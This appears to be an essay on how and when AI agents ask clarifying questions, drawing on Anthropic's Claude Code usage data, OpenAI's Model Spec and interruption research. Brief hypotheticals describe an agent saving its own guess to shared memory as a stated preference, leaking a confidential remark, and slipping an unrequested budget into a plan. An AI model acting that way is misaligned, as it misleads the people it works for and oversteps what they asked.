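A small model was trained to predict, from the user's first message alone, whether the user would later have to correct or clarify something. When it predicted this, it added an instruction to ask a clarifying question. With this help, Llama 3.1 8B handled 54 percent of the requests correctly, compared with an average of 23 percent for the models without it. The test probably overstates the benefit, because a similar predictor had chosen the requests. On ordinary conversations the predictor was only moderately better than chance, which isn't surprising, since a request like "Where is Iberia?" gives no sign that the user will have to clarify it.

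### Asking after the answer

PLEXUS came closest to asking a librarian's follow-up question. After presenting its suggestions, it asked users how likely the suggestions were to help. Users hadn't read the books yet, so they couldn't say whether the suggestions had helped, but they could say that the program had misunderstood them.

The recent studies don't show any system asking, after it answers, whether the answer met the user's need. In *AGENT-CQ* the question always comes before the search. Wen and colleagues counted questions that an agent asked before or instead of writing a report, so their figures wouldn't include one asked afterward. Shaikh and colleagues use "follow-up" to mean a request for more information or work, such as "Can you make it longer?", and have no category for checking whether an answer met the need.

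Many chatbots end with an offer to do something else, such as turning the answer into a table. Like the e-mail librarians' "Hope this helps!", this assumes that the answer was right, though it is friendlier than stopping abruptly. A research agent could instead ask, "Does this cover the patients you had in mind?" The surgeon would then only need to reply that the patients had had their tonsils out.

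## Asking when agents are fast, numerous and left to work alone

A simulated user answers at once and deals with one agent at a time. In ordinary use, the person who has to answer may be supervising several agents, busy with something else or asleep.

### How coding tools ask

Claude Code's question tool can send one to four questions at a time, each with two to four options, according to Anthropic's documentation. The work then pauses until somebody answers, however long that takes. If a long wait is likely, a developer can have the program shut down and resume later from the saved conversation.

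Developers who build this tool into their applications have to add their own box for other answers. The sample program in the documentation accepts free text, including "i don't know".

Claude Code asks questions especially often in plan mode, in which it reads the existing code, asks what it needs to know and proposes a plan before changing anything. GitHub's Spec Kit, which helps developers write a specification before the code, has a separate clarification step that asks up to five questions and adds the answers to the specification. In both cases, the questions come at the start, when the person is probably still there. Claude Code's subagents can't use the question tool, so their questions have to go through the main agent.

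*Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 2)* (Tzolov, 2026) describes a version of the tool that works with other companies' models. In its example, a traveller asks which EU country to visit next. The agent offers lists of interests, seasons and budgets, then recommends Portugal, Greece and Slovenia. Tzolov writes that this required no assumptions, but none of the questions he prints covers where the traveller has already been, which matters because they asked where to go next.

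### How often Claude Code asks

The best field data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and the gap grew as tasks got harder.

Anthropic then looked at the reasons, using 500,000 completed turns (stretches of work between one message from the person and the next) and 500,000 interruptions. These were the most common:

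| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To add missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
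| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches nearly three times as often as it stopped to clarify a vague request. Such a choice is a closed question about how to do the work, and it helps only if the agent has understood what the work is for.

Nearly a third of the interruptions supplied context or a correction. Claude might have got some of this by asking. But some people probably noticed the problem only when they saw Claude going wrong, like the library user who wanted a different John Stevens.

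These figures don't show whether Claude asked the right questions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessarily, and that plan mode may affect how often it asks. Complex tasks also leave more to ask about, so twice as many questions could still be too few. Claude sorted the reasons into groups, and the researchers couldn't check its sorting because privacy rules kept them from reading the conversations.

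### One person and twenty agents

Suppose one person supervises 20 agents, and each agent has three questions for every hour it works. If the agents never had to wait for answers, they would ask 60 questions an hour. Answering those questions at two minutes each would take 120 minutes, twice the time available.

In practice the agents would slow down, because an agent waiting for an answer doesn't ask anything new. The person can answer 30 questions an hour, and each answer keeps one agent busy for about 20 minutes. That makes about 600 minutes of work an hour, which is what ten agents could do without waiting. So the person spends the whole day answering questions and gets half the work 20 agents could do.

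The person can save time by grouping the questions or by letting the agents make some of the decisions. Suppose the person spends one of the two minutes per question remembering what the agent is doing and the other answering. The agents work on five projects, and the questions about each project can arrive together once an hour. Suppose also that 40 of the 60 questions are minor. For those, the agents can state their assumptions instead of asking, and the person needs only ten seconds to read each one.

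| Arrangement | Calculation | Minutes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Each question arrives separately | 60 × 2 | 120 |
| Questions arrive grouped by project | 5 × 1 + 60 × 1 | 65 |
| Assumptions replace minor questions | 20 × 2 + 40 × ⅙ | 47 |
| Both | 5 × 1 + 20 × 1 + 40 × ⅙ | 32 |

Ranking the questions by how much is at stake changes which ones get answered, though the total stays the same. A person who has time for 30 of the 60 and takes them in random order will answer only about ten of the 20 important ones. If the important questions come first, the person can answer all 20 in 40 minutes.

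Each method has a drawback. A question in an hourly batch waits half an hour on average, so the agent needs other work in the meantime. If one in 20 of the stated assumptions is wrong, the person has to catch two errors an hour while spending ten seconds on each line of the list. Ranking works only if the agent can tell which questions are important.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how many questions are minor. If only 20 are minor, assumptions alone still leave a total of 83 minutes.

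### The cost of an interruption

Two minutes a question may be too low an estimate for someone who is also doing other work. Shamsi Iqbal and Eric Horvitz logged 27 people's computer use for two weeks in a study published in 2007. After an e-mail or message alert, people spent an average of nearly ten minutes on whatever the alert led to, then took another 10 to 15 minutes to get back to concentrating on the original task. At that rate, three questions would use up an hour.

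That is probably too pessimistic for agents' questions, because people often drift from an alert to other things, whereas choosing between two options may take only seconds. But it suggests that someone who answers agents while writing reports all morning will lose much more time than the answers take.

In 1999, Horvitz proposed a way for software to decide when to interrupt. His example was LookOut, a program that read a person's e-mail and could set up meetings in their calendar. LookOut estimated how likely it was that the person wanted a meeting. It did nothing if this was unlikely, asked if the likelihood was in between, and opened the calendar and filled in the details if it was very likely. Horvitz set the two thresholds by weighing the benefit of a correct action against the annoyance of a wrong one or an unnecessary question. LookOut also learned how long people took to read messages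 of different lengths, so it could wait until they had finished.

The rule that compares *p* × *d* × *R* with *c* to decide whether to ask or proceed follows the same idea. But LookOut didn't share its user with other agents, while an agent's question can now delay others waiting for the same person. If nine others are waiting, a two-minute question delays each of them by two minutes, which adds 18 minutes of waiting to the two minutes of the person's time. An agent that doesn't know about the queue will underestimate *c* and ask too often.

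### Approving without reading

People who get too many questions may stop reading them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions can get them into the habit of confirming everything. The warning is plausible, but OpenAI gives no data to support it.

Anthropic's figures fit the warning, though they don't confirm it. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

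This reading is reasonable, but there are others. Anthropic points out that experienced users may give Claude harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted Claude more from the start, and more cautious users may have stopped using it before then.

The figures concern permission to act, so they are only indirect evidence about clarifying questions. Approving a harmless command without reading it does no damage, but a user who picks "weekly" without reading the question has given the agent a false requirement. Marking an option as recommended makes this easier. A developer could measure how often users answer this way by asking volunteers questions in which the recommended option contradicts something they said earlier, and counting how many choose it.

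There is also some evidence that people are less involved in complex work. Anthropic looked at 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude classified 87 percent of the actions on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on complex ones. The true shares are probably lower, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks have the most steps, so it makes sense that people approve a smaller share of those steps individually, but these tasks also give agents the most chances to misunderstand the client.

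### When nobody is there to answer

Suppose an agent asks at six in the evening whether the export should cover the current month or the previous one. The client sees the question at nine the next morning and answers it in ten seconds, but the agent has already lost 15 hours. If the agent had guessed, it could have built the file, the tests and the instructions overnight, but all of them might be wrong.

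In early 2026, few people left Claude Code alone for that long. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes, though the 45-minute figure had nearly doubled in three months. Anthropic stopped timing whenever Claude asked a question, so these times exclude the wait for an answer. They don't measure how much work stalls overnight or how much goes ahead on a wrong guess.

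While it waits, the agent can work on whatever doesn't depend on the answer, such as the code that reads the invoices. It could also build both versions, since the choice of month may change only a line or two. OpenAI recommended in 2025 that models ask and start work at the same time where possible.

Some delays are also easy to foresee. If the client says "I'm off home, have this ready by the morning", the agent should look for likely questions before it starts work and check that it has the passwords it needs, since missing access caused 12 percent of Claude's stops.

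### The same guess for everyone

A popular AI model tends to make the same guess every time it gets a vague request, while thousands of analysts would guess in different ways. Suppose a million people ask for an export button, and 30 percent of them need to export something other than the current screen. If the model always builds a button that exports the current screen, 300,000 people get the wrong file.

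Human analysts might make as many mistakes in total, but the mistakes would fall on different clients. When every agent runs the same model, a user with unusual needs gets the wrong result every time, and asking another copy for a second opinion is unlikely to help. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester. OpenAI wants the model to assume the user means Rochester, New York, and invite the user to correct it if not. This saves most people a question, but people in Rochester, Minnesota, have to correct the model repeatedly.

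Anthropic's field data can't show how often this happens, because they count the times Claude stopped, not the assumptions it made when it carried on. The company's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, points out that all copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so they tend to make the same choices, and consistent mistakes add up. It suggests that Claude imagine all the people who might send a particular message and work out which response would be best for them as a group.

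For the export button, that might mean saving the current screen but mentioning that the program can also produce a monthly report.

A shared mistake is also easier to find and correct. An analyst who misunderstands an export request may never learn that other analysts have made the same mistake, but a developer who sees thousands of users correct the same assumption can change the default for everyone or have the model ask. Developers could look for such mistakes in the 32 percent of interruptions that added context or a correction.

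### Remembering earlier answers

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. They will soon get tired of repeating how they like dates written. If the agent remembers the answer, or 20 agents share it, they only have to give it once. In the example with 60 questions an hour, reusing answers to 15 of them would save 30 minutes.

An old answer can also be wrong for a new request. The client may have wanted weekly figures for only one project, or may have a different auditor this year. OpenAI added guidance on this when it revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that models should not treat a single request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. Models should also keep what the user said separate from what they inferred about the user, and an inferred preference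 must never override an explicit instruction from the same person.

Once a guess is saved in an agent's memory, it can look like something a person said. An agent that assumed an auditor wanted weekly figures, and heard no objection, could save "auditor wants weekly figures" for every other agent to read. It would be safer to save a preference only if someone stated it, and to record who said it, when and about which project.

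Privacy is also a problem. In another example from the revised Spec, a user once told the model that she was pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. A client might tell one agent in confidence that the company is about to change auditors. If that agent shares the information with another, the second agent could include it in an e-mail to the current auditor.

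### Interviewing thousands of people

An AI system can also question far more people than a team of analysts. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel reported an experiment with 70,000 job applicants. A recruitment firm randomly assigned them to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by a voice AI, or to choose between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

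The AI's interviews led to 12 percent more job offers than the human recruiters' interviews, and 17 percent more applicants were still in the job after 30 days. The transcripts showed that the AI also drew out more information that mattered for hiring. Of the applicants who had a choice, 78 percent chose the AI.

This experiment is much stronger evidence than a test with simulated users, because the applicants were real and the researchers could see what happened afterwards. But a recruiter knows in advance roughly what to ask, and applicants expect to spend time on their answers. The experiment doesn't show that an AI can discover a need that neither side has thought of.

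For the export button, an agent's ability to reach many people may help most. If 40 employees will use the button, the agent could interview all of them and discover that three deal with the auditor. But ten-minute interviews would take nearly seven hours of the employees' time, so it would be better to first ask everyone one question, such as "Who will you send the file to?", and then interview only those three.

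### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model that gets an unclear request should first look for the missing information in the conversation, in files or on the web. It should then weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the trouble of asking. Usually it should make an attempt and mention what would help it do better, unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too vague.

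If a user wants help with a Valentine's card for her husband, OpenAI wants the model to ask about him, since a generic card would be of little use. But if a developer asks for a program in another language and wants only code in return, the model should not ask where the code will run. In OpenAI's example, it states its assumption in a code comment instead. That is a weak safeguard, since Claude also left a comment about its placeholder in Bun, and the error still got through.

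Under the 2025 version, the person and the model should agree on limits before longer tasks, including when the model must stop and ask. In one example, before booking a business trip to London, the model lists what it plans to do, assumes the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks whether the list is right. This replaces a series of questions with one. But the list also includes a budget of $4,000, which the user never mentioned, and a busy person could easily approve the list without noticing it.

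OpenAI organised the October 2026 version of its Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgment where their instructions run out. Cornelißen reports that under the new version, models should state an assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive. For example, an agent that normally pays bills automatically should check with the user if the bank details on a bill have changed.

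Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible meanings where it can. It should also check with users who might regret their request on reflection, but it must not treat its prediction of their decision as a decision they have made. An agent could therefore ask whether anyone outside the company will use the export, but it could not build an auditor's report instead of the button on its own initiative.

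Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. The example of the changed bank details has an obvious answer, because almost anyone would check before paying. A harder example would be a clear request for an export button from a client who seems to know what they want.

Anthropic's constitution gives similar advice with fewer detailed rules. It asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when they are genuinely ambiguous. When Claude works alone, it should look for ways to avoid long waits, such as leaving a question for a person while it continues other work, or making choices that are easy to reverse. It should be most willing to stop just before an action that could destroy something.

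Models may not always follow this advice. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. Anthropic says that getting agents to pursue the goals users would want is one of the harder unsolved problems in building them, and that it depends on the agent knowing when to stop and ask.
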